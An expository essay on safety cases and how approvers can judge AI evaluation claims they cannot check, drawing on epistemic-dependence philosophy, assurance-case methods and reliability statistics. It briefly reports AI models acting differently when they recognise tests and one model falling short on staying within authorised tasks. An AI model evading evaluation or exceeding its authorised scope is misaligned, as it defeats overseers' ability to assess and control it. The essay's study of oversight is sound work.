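# Safety cases and sign-off for AI evaluations that reviewers cannot fully judge

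## What it means to approve a claim one cannot check

In safety approval, a person or body with authority over a risky project decides whether it may go ahead, based on evidence that others have gathered. Nuclear regulators do this for reactors, and aviation authorities do it for aircraft. Companies that build the most capable AI models now do something similar before releasing them. In all these fields, approvers often cannot check everything they approve.

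Suppose an AI company's own staff test a new model and write a forty-page report, concluding that the model cannot break into well-protected computer systems unless a person guides each step. A board member who spent her career in finance receives the report and must vote by Friday to approve or refuse the release.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a board committee with seats like hers, the Safety and Security Committee. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership accepted or rejected them, and the committee oversaw those decisions. By September 2026 the committee had the final say on whether to release a new model, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report on a new appointment to the board. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that month, concluded that the company's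 Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Weeks later OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks, the company's head of safety systems said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The imaginary board member has the opposite kind of finding to judge, that a dangerous ability is absent. This is harder to establish, because a failed attempt may reflect the limits of the model or of the people who tested it.

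Her report forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Here the evidence comes from AI safety evaluations, which test or study a system's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or its safeguards. The argument is an inability argument, because it rests on what the model cannot do. An assessor is anyone who examines a safety claim, and the assessment is independent if the assessor neither produced the claim nor answers to those who did.

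A regulator is a public body with legal power to permit a project, forbid it or attach conditions. A government does not become a model's regulator just by examining it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 After US Scrutiny* reports that US officials tested the model before its launch in July 2026 and that OpenAI made changes as a result, but the White House denied that this amounted to approval. Sign-off is a named person's or body's recorded approval that lets a project go on to its next stage, such as the board member's vote. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several more sign-offs, since the company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

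### Four reasons a reviewer may be unable to judge

Sometimes a reviewer lacks knowledge that someone else has. The board member cannot tell whether the practice networks in the tests resemble a bank's real defences. A security engineer could tell her in an afternoon, so the remedy is to ask one, or to appoint one to the board if the question recurs.

Expertise is of little use without access and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. It got four, and it narrowed the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Better biologists would not have solved this problem, because SecureBio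 needed more days and someone with the power to delay the release until it had them.

It may also be that nobody knows yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to ensure test results are informative outside the test setting. If no one can say how well a score on practice networks predicts what a model will do on real ones, a second adviser will not know either. Only research can fully resolve this. Until it does, the board can make a smaller decision, such as releasing the model to a few known customers, and record the doubt and risk that it knowingly accepts.

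The system under review may also outperform its reviewers or mislead them. A model may write code too intricate for them to follow, or it may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe no one is watching. More tests of the same kind could then do harm, since each clean result would make the board more confident while adding little to what it knows. The reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on the system's cooperation, or a result that is easy to check even when the work behind it is not, as when a weak chess player can see who won a game without being able to follow the moves.

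These gaps often occur together, and it matters which one a board thinks it has. A board that mistakes an immature science for a shortage of advisers will hire consultants and probably be left with the same uncertainty. Even so, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. It is hard to say how much someone in the board member's position can justifiably rely on them.

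### Hardwig on believing through other people

Philosophers have mostly studied the case in which the expert knows and the layperson does not. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the standard modern statement. Suppose that A has evidence for a proposition p and B does not, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe p, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, cannot weigh A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He thinks that denying this would lead to the paradox that the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, because each of them could check a smaller share of the whole.

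But B's reasons are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for p. Hardwig draws this distinction because the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. His second reason is that a chain of appeals to authority, in which B trusts C, who trusts A, is unsound unless it ends with someone who has the evidence.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced, and none of them could have done the experiment alone. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. The report on the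 board member's desk is probably a smaller example of the same dependence, since its lead author may be relying on colleagues for the design of the practice networks, the scoring and the statistics.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections but must leave the expert to judge whether they are good ones, and that being rational sometimes means declining to think for oneself. He allows exceptions, all of which concern the expert rather than the subject. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, may be lying or unwilling to admit a mistake, or may be covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself, but they may be a layperson's only grounds for refusing to defer.

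Two things limit how far this binds the board member. First, Hardwig's expert is someone whose sustained inquiry makes error less likely on the question at hand. If nobody yet knows how to settle the question, nobody in the chain of trust is an expert in this sense, however able and honest they are. Second, she has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. She can defer entirely to the security staff on what the model can do and still refuse the release, because they have no special authority over how much risk the company should impose on other people, or how sure it should be before imposing it.

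### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig later called the layperson's trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out to show that this trust need not be blind. He considers a novice who faces two putative experts who disagree, and who cannot rely on her own opinion of the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

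An expert's arguments give a novice limited help. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and she is also badly placed to see how strongly they support the conclusion. If two experts debate and one rebuts every point while the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence of who knows more. The board member cannot make this comparison, because she has a single report and no opposing expert. She would have to ask somebody to argue the other side, and then be wary of polished delivery, which Goldman concedes is a poor guide.

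On agreement, Goldman's result is worth stating exactly. Let H be the claim that the model lacks the ability, let X stand for the first team's accepting H, and let Y stand for the second team's accepting it. The weight of their joint verdict is the ratio of its probability if H is true to its probability if H is false, which factors as follows:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

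If the second team is as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, the right-hand ratio equals one and the second opinion adds nothing. This can happen even if the second team does not always agree with the first. In an invented example, suppose the company's team would report "cannot" nine times in ten if the model lacked the ability, and three times in ten if the model had it. A board member who began at even odds should move to three to one, or 75 per cent, after a "cannot" report. If a second team with the same accuracy ran fully separate tests and also reported "cannot", she should move to nine to one, or 90 per cent. If the second team instead read the first team's report and would have found it convincing whether or not the model had the ability, she should stay at 75 per cent.

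Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add support for a claim. The second expert may reach the same conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment. Or she may start from the first expert's reasons, look for defeaters (specific grounds for doubt) that he never considered, and find that they fail. The board member currently has neither kind of second opinion, but she could commission either.

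The reviewer can confirm in minutes that the authors trained in computer security, but that training doesn't show that anyone can predict what a new model will be able to do.

The authors' interests are nearly as easy to find out, since they work for a company that wants to sell the model. To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove bias in every case, but it would be careless to ignore it. Using assessors from outside the company does not fully remove the problem. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed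 paths professionally with those they assess.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. Novices can use them because a claim that only experts can assess now may later be one that anyone can check. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, extends the point to whole professions. He cannot assess an aeronautical engineer's statements, but he trusts the discipline, and therefore its licences, because planes rarely crash. He calls a field a cognitive island if it offers outsiders no such test and no link to another field that does, so that only experts can recognise its experts.

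Later events only partly test a claim about what an AI model cannot do. If a stranger gets the model to break into a bank next month, that will show the report was wrong. If no break-in is reported, the report may have been right, or nobody may have tried hard, or the victim may not have noticed. A decision not to release the model produces even less evidence, because the public never uses it. The testers' track record is also short, and each new model differs from those on which they built it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote as a new member of the company's safety committee that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is Goldman's fifth source, and it is a sound standard for accidents that a society can survive and learn from, but it doesn't help with a harm so large that society must prevent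 the first instance.

On Friday, the board member can judge the claim by the credentials and interests of the people making it, and by their thin track record. She won't hear an opposing argument or learn whether independent experts agree unless she asks.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even all of Goldman's criteria together would let a novice identify the real expert. Levy argues that well-prepared debaters outshine real experts, and that judging whether a consensus is suitably independent takes detailed knowledge of the field, because scientists routinely and properly depend on one another. Each side accuses the other of bias, and where a dispute persists, the track records are usually disputed too. Novices do use Goldman's criteria, Levy says, but only to extend trust they already have to new people and claims. Someone who starts out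 trusting the wrong institutions will therefore extend that trust to the wrong people and claims, however diligently they apply the criteria. He would rather change the environment so that signs of trustworthiness better match reliability, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did when buyers could no longer know sellers personally.

Levy seems right about citizens watching television, who have to rely on the evidence they are given. A board or a regulator is in a stronger position because it can have new evidence produced. It can order a second test by people who have not seen the first, require a list of the testers' financial ties, or keep a record of past predictions and how they turned out. Much of safety approval consists of arrangements like these, and whether they work depends on whether the signs they produce indicate reliable judgement.

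### Claim, argument, people and process

A reviewer who approves a safety claim may have judged any of four things, including the claim itself and the argument for it. Judging the claim means finding out whether the model can break into the systems, which requires running the tests or being able to weigh the results first-hand. Judging the argument means asking whether the results, if accurate, support the conclusion. A non-specialist can sometimes do this. For example, the board member might notice that the staff tested an earlier version of the model, or that they tested it against one type of network but drew a conclusion about well-protected systems in general.

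Judging the people means asking whether the authors are competent, honest and free enough to report bad news. Credentials, interests, track records and performance in debate all bear on this. Aviation regulators rely heavily on this kind of judgment when they authorise a manufacturer's own engineers to make findings for them. Judging the process means asking whether the testers had enough time, whether a second team worked separately, whether the report includes the unfavourable results, and what happened to anyone who objected.

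The claim, the argument for it, the people and the process can each be sound when another is not. Careful and honest people can run a faultless process and be wrong, and a poor argument can have a true conclusion. Outsiders tend to find the people and the process easier to judge than the claim, but they learn less about the model from judging them. Hardwig's point about chains applies here. A board may reasonably approve on the strength of people and process alone, provided that somebody further down the chain has judged the claim on the evidence. If each signatory has relied on the others to do that, the signatures give the claim no support.

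If a board member writes only "Approved" with her name and the date, later readers may assume that she judged the model herself. She could instead write that she read the argument and found no gaps she could see, that she confirmed the testers had the time they asked for, and that she did not judge for herself whether the model can break into a bank.

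## Safety cases and what a non-specialist can check in them

A board member can look for gaps in an argument only if somebody has written it down. Prescriptive safety rules do not require a written argument. Under such rules, the regulator lists what a company must do, such as fitting a certain kind of valve and inspecting it twice a year, and an inspector checks that the company has done it. The reasons for thinking these measures are enough stay with the people who wrote the rules. Where a regulator requires a safety case, the company must work out what could go wrong at its own site, explain what it has done about each danger and argue that this is enough. The regulator then challenges the argument.

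The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces them to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain to 1965. They spread to offshore oil after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that prescriptive rules alone were not enough, and Britain introduced safety cases for offshore installations in the early 1990s.

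Wilkinson (2014), in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, explains why rules alone did not suit North Sea installations. These ranged from floating drilling rigs to fixed production platforms, many different companies ran them, and even platforms that looked alike usually had their own design and equipment. Rule-writers also could not have kept up with changes in the technology. Prescription suits US Navy submarines well because one organisation runs a small number of designs. Wilkinson worked for the offshore regulator from 1991 to 2001 and helped to develop the new regime, so he is not a neutral source, but he presents rules and safety cases as compatible. Cullen recommended both. A British operator must follow rules about what a safety case contains, but it makes its own arguments within it.

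A weakness of this arrangement is that the party that wants approval writes the argument for granting it. Much of the later work on safety cases has gone into making such arguments easier to inspect.

### From Toulmin's model to Assurance 2.0

Most of that work goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that everyday arguments have more parts than premises and a conclusion. Take the claim that a lift can safely carry eight people. The data are the results of last month's test, in which the lift held more than that weight. The warrant is the general rule that links the data to the claim, here that a lift which holds a heavier load in a test will hold a lighter one in use. Backing is whatever supports the warrant, such as the physics of steel cables. A qualifier is a word such as "presumably" that shows how firmly the claim holds, and a rebuttal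 is a circumstance in which the claim fails, such as somebody having replaced the cable since the test.

Researchers at the University of York tried to apply this model directly to industrial safety cases. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a summary prepared for Britain's national research assessment, they found that engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking down engineering goals to create Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Adelard describes how the engineer splits each goal, meaning a claim about the system, into sub-goals until available evidence can support each one directly. GSN diagrams show goals as rectangles, strategies for splitting goals as parallelograms, and evidence, called solutions, as circles.

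Adelard's notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, also dates from the 1990s and has the same tree shape as GSN, with plainer names. A GSN goal is a claim, a strategy is an argument, and a solution is evidence, so anyone who can read one kind of diagram can soon read the other.

Neither kind of tree guarantees good reasoning. A line from three sub-claims to the claim above them may mean that they prove it or only that they make it more likely, and a reader may not be able to tell which. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose making each step deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. Suppose an engineer argues that a machine is safe because she has dealt with hazards one, two and three. The step is deductive only if there are no other hazards, so she must add that as a "side claim" and support it with evidence.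 If she can't yet do so, she adds a side claim that something is missing and leaves it visibly unsupported, so that readers can see the doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five basic kinds of step, to limit the variety of arguments that a reader meets. An engineer may split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with another that supports it, calculate one value from others, or draw a fact from a piece of evidence. They also want to keep general theories, such as an account of when random testing shows that software is reliable, outside individual cases. Experts could then review a theory once for use in many cases. This would help a non-specialist a great deal, since she could ask whether the right people had approved the theory instead of assessing it herself. So far this is mostly a hope, since Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse of argument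 patterns, an older idea with a similar purpose, particularly between organisations.

Evidence has to meet a stricter test too. It must be more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, which is the comparison that Goldman applied to a second expert's opinion. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, expresses this as a score, where e is the evidence and c the claim:

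[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A score near zero means the evidence does little to settle the question, and a negative score means it counts against the claim. The "cannot" report from the invented security team in the earlier example would score 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby do not advise putting numbers on these probabilities in most cases. They think it is enough to ask roughly how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

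Assurance 2.0 also includes defeaters in the case itself. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim well enough. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Engineers search for both, record what they find, and then either show that each doubt is mistaken or change the system or the argument. The case is "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Residual doubts are allowed if someone has examined each one and consciously accepted it.

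Indefeasibility is a demanding standard, and a reader can't tell whether a case meets it just by reading the case. A long list of answered objections might mean that the search for objections was thorough, or only that it turned up many easy ones. The method is also new. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a case.

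### A small case and two attacks on it

Bloomfield and Rushby develop an example from nuclear practice, in which engineers use random tests to show that a system is reliable. With some invented details, it might concern the software that shuts down a reactor when conditions become dangerous:

1. **Top claim:** when conditions in this reactor require a shutdown, the software fails to order one less than once in a thousand times.
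2. **Argument:** a long enough unbroken run of successful random tests supports the top claim, according to the theory of statistical testing. A side claim is that the theory applies here, which requires that the tests resemble the demands the software will meet in use.
3. **First sub-claim:** the software responded correctly to 4,600 test demands in succession, and nobody observed any other failure.
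4. **Second sub-claim:** the test process was sound. The engineers followed the procedure, they tested the same software that the reactor uses, and their test oracle, the means of deciding whether each response was correct, is reliable. A side claim is that nothing else could have spoiled the tests.
5. **Evidence:** the test report, the test logs, the software version records, and the records of how the engineers checked the oracle.

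Software that fails on average once in a thousand demands has only about a one per cent chance of getting through 4,600 in a row, so such a run is good evidence that the failure rate is lower. The first sub-claim therefore has to rule out failures during the run. "The software passed 4,600 tests" would be true of almost any software tested for long enough, because it allows for failures in between.

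The first attack comes from Bloomfield and Rushby. The engineers checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The oracle would have passed that check whether or not it judges the changed requirements correctly, so the check's evidential score on that point is zero unless the engineers know more about how the oracle works. This defeater undercuts the second sub-claim without showing it to be false. The engineers can answer it by checking the oracle again or by showing that the changes don't affect these tests.

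For the second attack, suppose a reviewer reads the site's shift log and finds an earlier test session that is missing from the report. During that session the software failed to order a shutdown. The testers blamed a loose cable, tightened it and started counting again from zero. The failure rebuts the first sub-claim, which includes the statement that nobody observed any other failure. If the engineers can reproduce the fault by loosening the cable, that would support their explanation, and they could reword the sub-claim to mention the excluded session. If they cannot, they may have to investigate the software and repeat the tests, or ask for approval of a weaker claim. The approver could also accept the doubt about the cable explanation as a residual doubt, but the record should then state what could happen in the reactor if the explanation is wrong.

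### What the board member could check

A power company board member who received this case could learn a good deal from it without knowing any nuclear engineering. She could see that it covers only one reactor and one version of the software, so it gives her no basis for approving a second reactor or next year's update. She could ask how the testers defined a correct shutdown order and, if they counted one that arrived ten seconds late, why that delay is acceptable. She could test the logic by asking whether the top claim could be false even if every sub-claim were true. She could look for unanswered defeaters and for branches that end in a claim with nothing supporting it. She could also follow a reference to a test log and confirm that the log exists, that its date and version number are right, and that the number of tests matches the report.

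She could not tell whether the oracle judges responses correctly, whether random tests resemble real reactor emergencies, or whether the theory of statistical testing is true. She would need specialists to answer these questions, but the tree at least shows her which ones to ask. She might notice a missing branch, such as a power cut during a shutdown, but she could not know that the list of hazards is complete.

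Some evidence from real safety cases supports this division of labour. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could analyse. Two concerned European air traffic and were still preliminary. In the third, developers argued that a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay would meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. Two of the paper's authors read each case separately, marked what they took to be faulty reasoning, and then agreed on a final list. For the air traffic cases, they read only the main argument diagrams, which were nine pages in one case and two in the other.

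They found 29 fallacies in the case for flying aircraft closer together vertically, 14 in the case for managing all of Europe's airspace as a whole, and two in the waste case. The board member could have spotted many of these faults. In the first case, four premises supported a claim that there was enough evidence for the validity of flight crew training. Only one of them concerned validity. The other three stated that the planners had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training would work. In the whole-airspace case, the authors argued that the whole was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

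The two readers often disagreed. Both had marked only eight of the 45 fallacies on the final lists, partly because one reader stopped marking a repeated error after the first few instances while the other marked every one. But each also marked two ambiguous passages in the first case, with no overlap. They later decided that one of the three faults marked in the waste case was valid reasoning. A board that relies on this kind of reading should probably use at least two people who work separately and then compare notes.

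Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, drawing on five existing lists, for engineers with no training in logic. One of these, arguing from ignorance, is relevant to the AI company's report. Its author commits this fallacy by concluding that the model cannot break into a protected system just because nobody has seen it do so. The reasoning is acceptable if the testers searched hard enough for a counterexample and found none. The board member can check whether the report describes such a search, but she would need a specialist to tell her whether it was hard enough.

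The study is a limited guide to what laypeople can do. The readers knew at least the basics of logic, which many board members do not. They judged the form of the arguments and did not investigate whether the systems were safe, so nobody knows how many of the 45 faults concealed a real danger. Greenwell and colleagues also compiled the list on the assumption that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, so the list offers little protection against a dishonest author. They planned controlled trials to find out whether it makes reviewers more accurate.

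Ladkin (2014) points out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that it is often a mistake to infer that a system is dangerous from serious gaps in its safety argument. A board that finds such gaps still has good reason to withhold approval until someone fills them.

### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Finding gaps after the event may not be enough if the process that produced the safety case is biased towards a favourable answer. This is the best-known criticism of safety cases, and it comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT who advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on an email list for safety engineers, she recalled that many people at the time of the commission thought safety cases would solve the industry's problems. After studying the subject, she wrote against adopting a safety case regime in the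 United States.

Leveson (2011) objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's complaints resemble those of the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

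Leveson advised engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Squair (2014) made a similar proposal in the email discussion, saying he would trust safety cases more if reviewers with no stake in the project attacked them mercilessly, and more still if the case itself argued that the system is unsafe. Assurance 2.0 includes a similar exercise called a countercase, in which a separate team argues for the opposite of the top claim. A countercase needs only one strong objection, or "defeater", to succeed, whereas the original case must withstand all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a wholly independent team may spend its time on objections that are irrelevant to the original argument. When they wrote, they had not yet evaluated countercases in practice.

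Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, but replies that Britain and Australia rely on the regulator to counteract it through rigorous challenge. He criticises Leveson for neglecting the regulator's role. This is a fair reply, but it means the safety case is only as good as the people who challenge it. Wilkinson himself notes that regulators in those two countries have had higher status and pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past.

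A second disagreement is about whether prescriptive rules avoid the problem. Leveson argued in the email discussion that they do, because a company that must follow a set process cannot choose which information to give the regulator. She is right about the company, but somebody had to decide that the process was sufficient. Wilkinson observes that a prescriptive rule amounts to a promise that those who follow it will be safe, which is just as hard to prove. Leveson's argument is strongest for mature technology, where long experience has shown which measures work, and much weaker for a new kind of system, because nobody yet knows which rules to write.

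### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

These arguments matter more because no one has shown that industries with safety cases have fewer disasters. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson answers that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the figures he points to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot be used to compare the periods before and after it. Major disasters are also too rare to show a trend, and counts of minor injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

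NASA sponsored two reports by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill on assurance cases, a wider term than safety cases that also covers properties such as security. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017) addressed their effectiveness. Habli and colleagues report that the second report drew only on published literature, which included very little systematic research, and on interviews in which people described their own experience.

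The researchers identified seven claims in this material about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification. None of the claims is that assurance cases reduce accidents, so all seven could be true even if the accident rate stayed the same.

Although Habli and colleagues work on safety cases themselves, they call the evidence for the method's value poor. They describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Companies seldom release their safety cases, and no company is likely to pay to build the same system twice so that researchers can compare two methods. The same difficulties affect most other safety activities, including the prescriptive standards that critics of safety cases prefer. Habli and colleagues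 therefore think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives and study how each affects what engineers do. Safety cases certainly cost money that a company might otherwise spend on a different safety measure.

A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra for Britain's safety regulator, which Wilkinson quotes, suggests how safety cases might help. It covered the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime, so it too measured opinion more than accidents. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, but there was good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured and rigorous way before they prepared a safety case. If this structured thinking is the main benefit, it goes mostly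 to the people who write the case, and a company that pays consultants to write one may get a persuasive document but little understanding of its own operations.

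## How much confidence tests, proofs and combined evidence can give

A well-organised safety case can still rest on weak evidence, so an approver needs to know roughly how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. The approver can calculate this with fairly simple arithmetic for a run of tests without a failure.

### The bound from failure-free testing

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each time somebody uses it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent of one another, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. A reviewer chooses a small number α, the risk of a lucky run that she is willing to take, and finds the value of p at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

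e^(−np) = α, so p = −ln(α) / n

After n tests without a failure, a reviewer can claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is below −ln(α)/n. This bound is about 3/n for 95 per cent confidence and about 4.6/n for 99 per cent.

Suppose the AI company's security staff have their model attack practice networks 3,000 times, and it never gets in. A break-in would count as a failure because it would show that the safety claim is false. At 95 per cent confidence, the probability of a break-in on a similar attempt is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At a rate just below that, a million such attempts with the released model would lead to nearly a thousand break-ins.

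A company that wants to show a failure probability below one in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence needs 4.6/0.0001, or about 46,000, tests without a failure. The reactor software in the earlier example needed only 4,600 because its target was ten times less strict. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent has a smaller effect, requiring only about 50 per cent more tests. A single failure also increases the number of tests needed. If the testers in the reactor example had counted the failure they left out, they would have needed about 6,600 tests in total, which gave them a motive to blame the loose cable.

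A confidence of 95 per cent means that a system with a failure probability at or above the bound would produce such a clean run at most 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true. To work out that chance, the reviewer also needs an opinion of the system from before the tests. If she started by thinking every failure probability between zero and one equally likely, the chance that the claim is true is almost the same as the confidence. With the same starting opinion, the chance that the next m tests will all pass after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, she should give only even odds that the next 3,001 will all pass.

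As in the reactor example, all of this depends on a reliable test oracle and realistic tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses "realistic" to mean that each situation is as likely to come up in testing as in real use. This is hard to arrange for an AI model, because its users may try things that no tester thought of.

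### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion per flight hour. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a still stricter requirement: no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

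They then considered two ways around the problem. One is to predict reliability from the rate at which a program improves as engineers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to run tests faster than the system receives inputs in use, which helps with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 16 months. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time.

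A more promising idea is to have three teams write separate versions of the software and decide each output by majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can confirm by testing that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

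An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticized safety cases, also gives direct evidence against assuming independence. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers working apart can make the same mistakes, perhaps because they find the same parts of a problem hard.

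Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that software in the most critical roles has usually not been rigorously shown to meet its numerical dependability target. These targets are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Aircraft software may well be as reliable as the rule requires, but tests cannot establish that, so an authority that insists on the figure has to accept some other kind of evidence.

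### What a small doubt does to a strong claim

Other kinds of evidence usually reach the approver as an expert's judgement. An engineer might say that, given how the developers built and checked a system, she is 99 per cent sure it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues asked what failure probability an approver could safely assume from such a statement.

Let y be the claimed failure probability and x the doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false. In the worst case that fits these two numbers, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

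(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, this comes to 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099, or about one in 91. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, x. If the engineers improved the claim to one in a billion and the doubt stayed at 1 per cent, the result would still be about one in 100. An approver who needs one in 1,000 and has a claim of one in 10,000 can use the claim only if she is at least 99.91 per cent confident in it. Bishop and colleagues took up the question partly because, when British regulators approved the software for the Sizewell B reactor, it was unclear how they should treat the last 1 per cent of doubt.

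The worst case is very pessimistic because a system that failed every time would fail its first test, so a few tests make a large difference. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any tests, the failure probability that can safely be assumed is about one in 95. After 50 clean tests, it is about one in 1,750. Without the expert's opinion, 50 clean tests would show only that the failure probability is below about 6 per cent. The judgement and the tests together therefore support a much stronger claim than either does alone.

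This works only if the tests would have exposed a system much worse than claimed, which is doubtful for an AI model that can recognise the tests.

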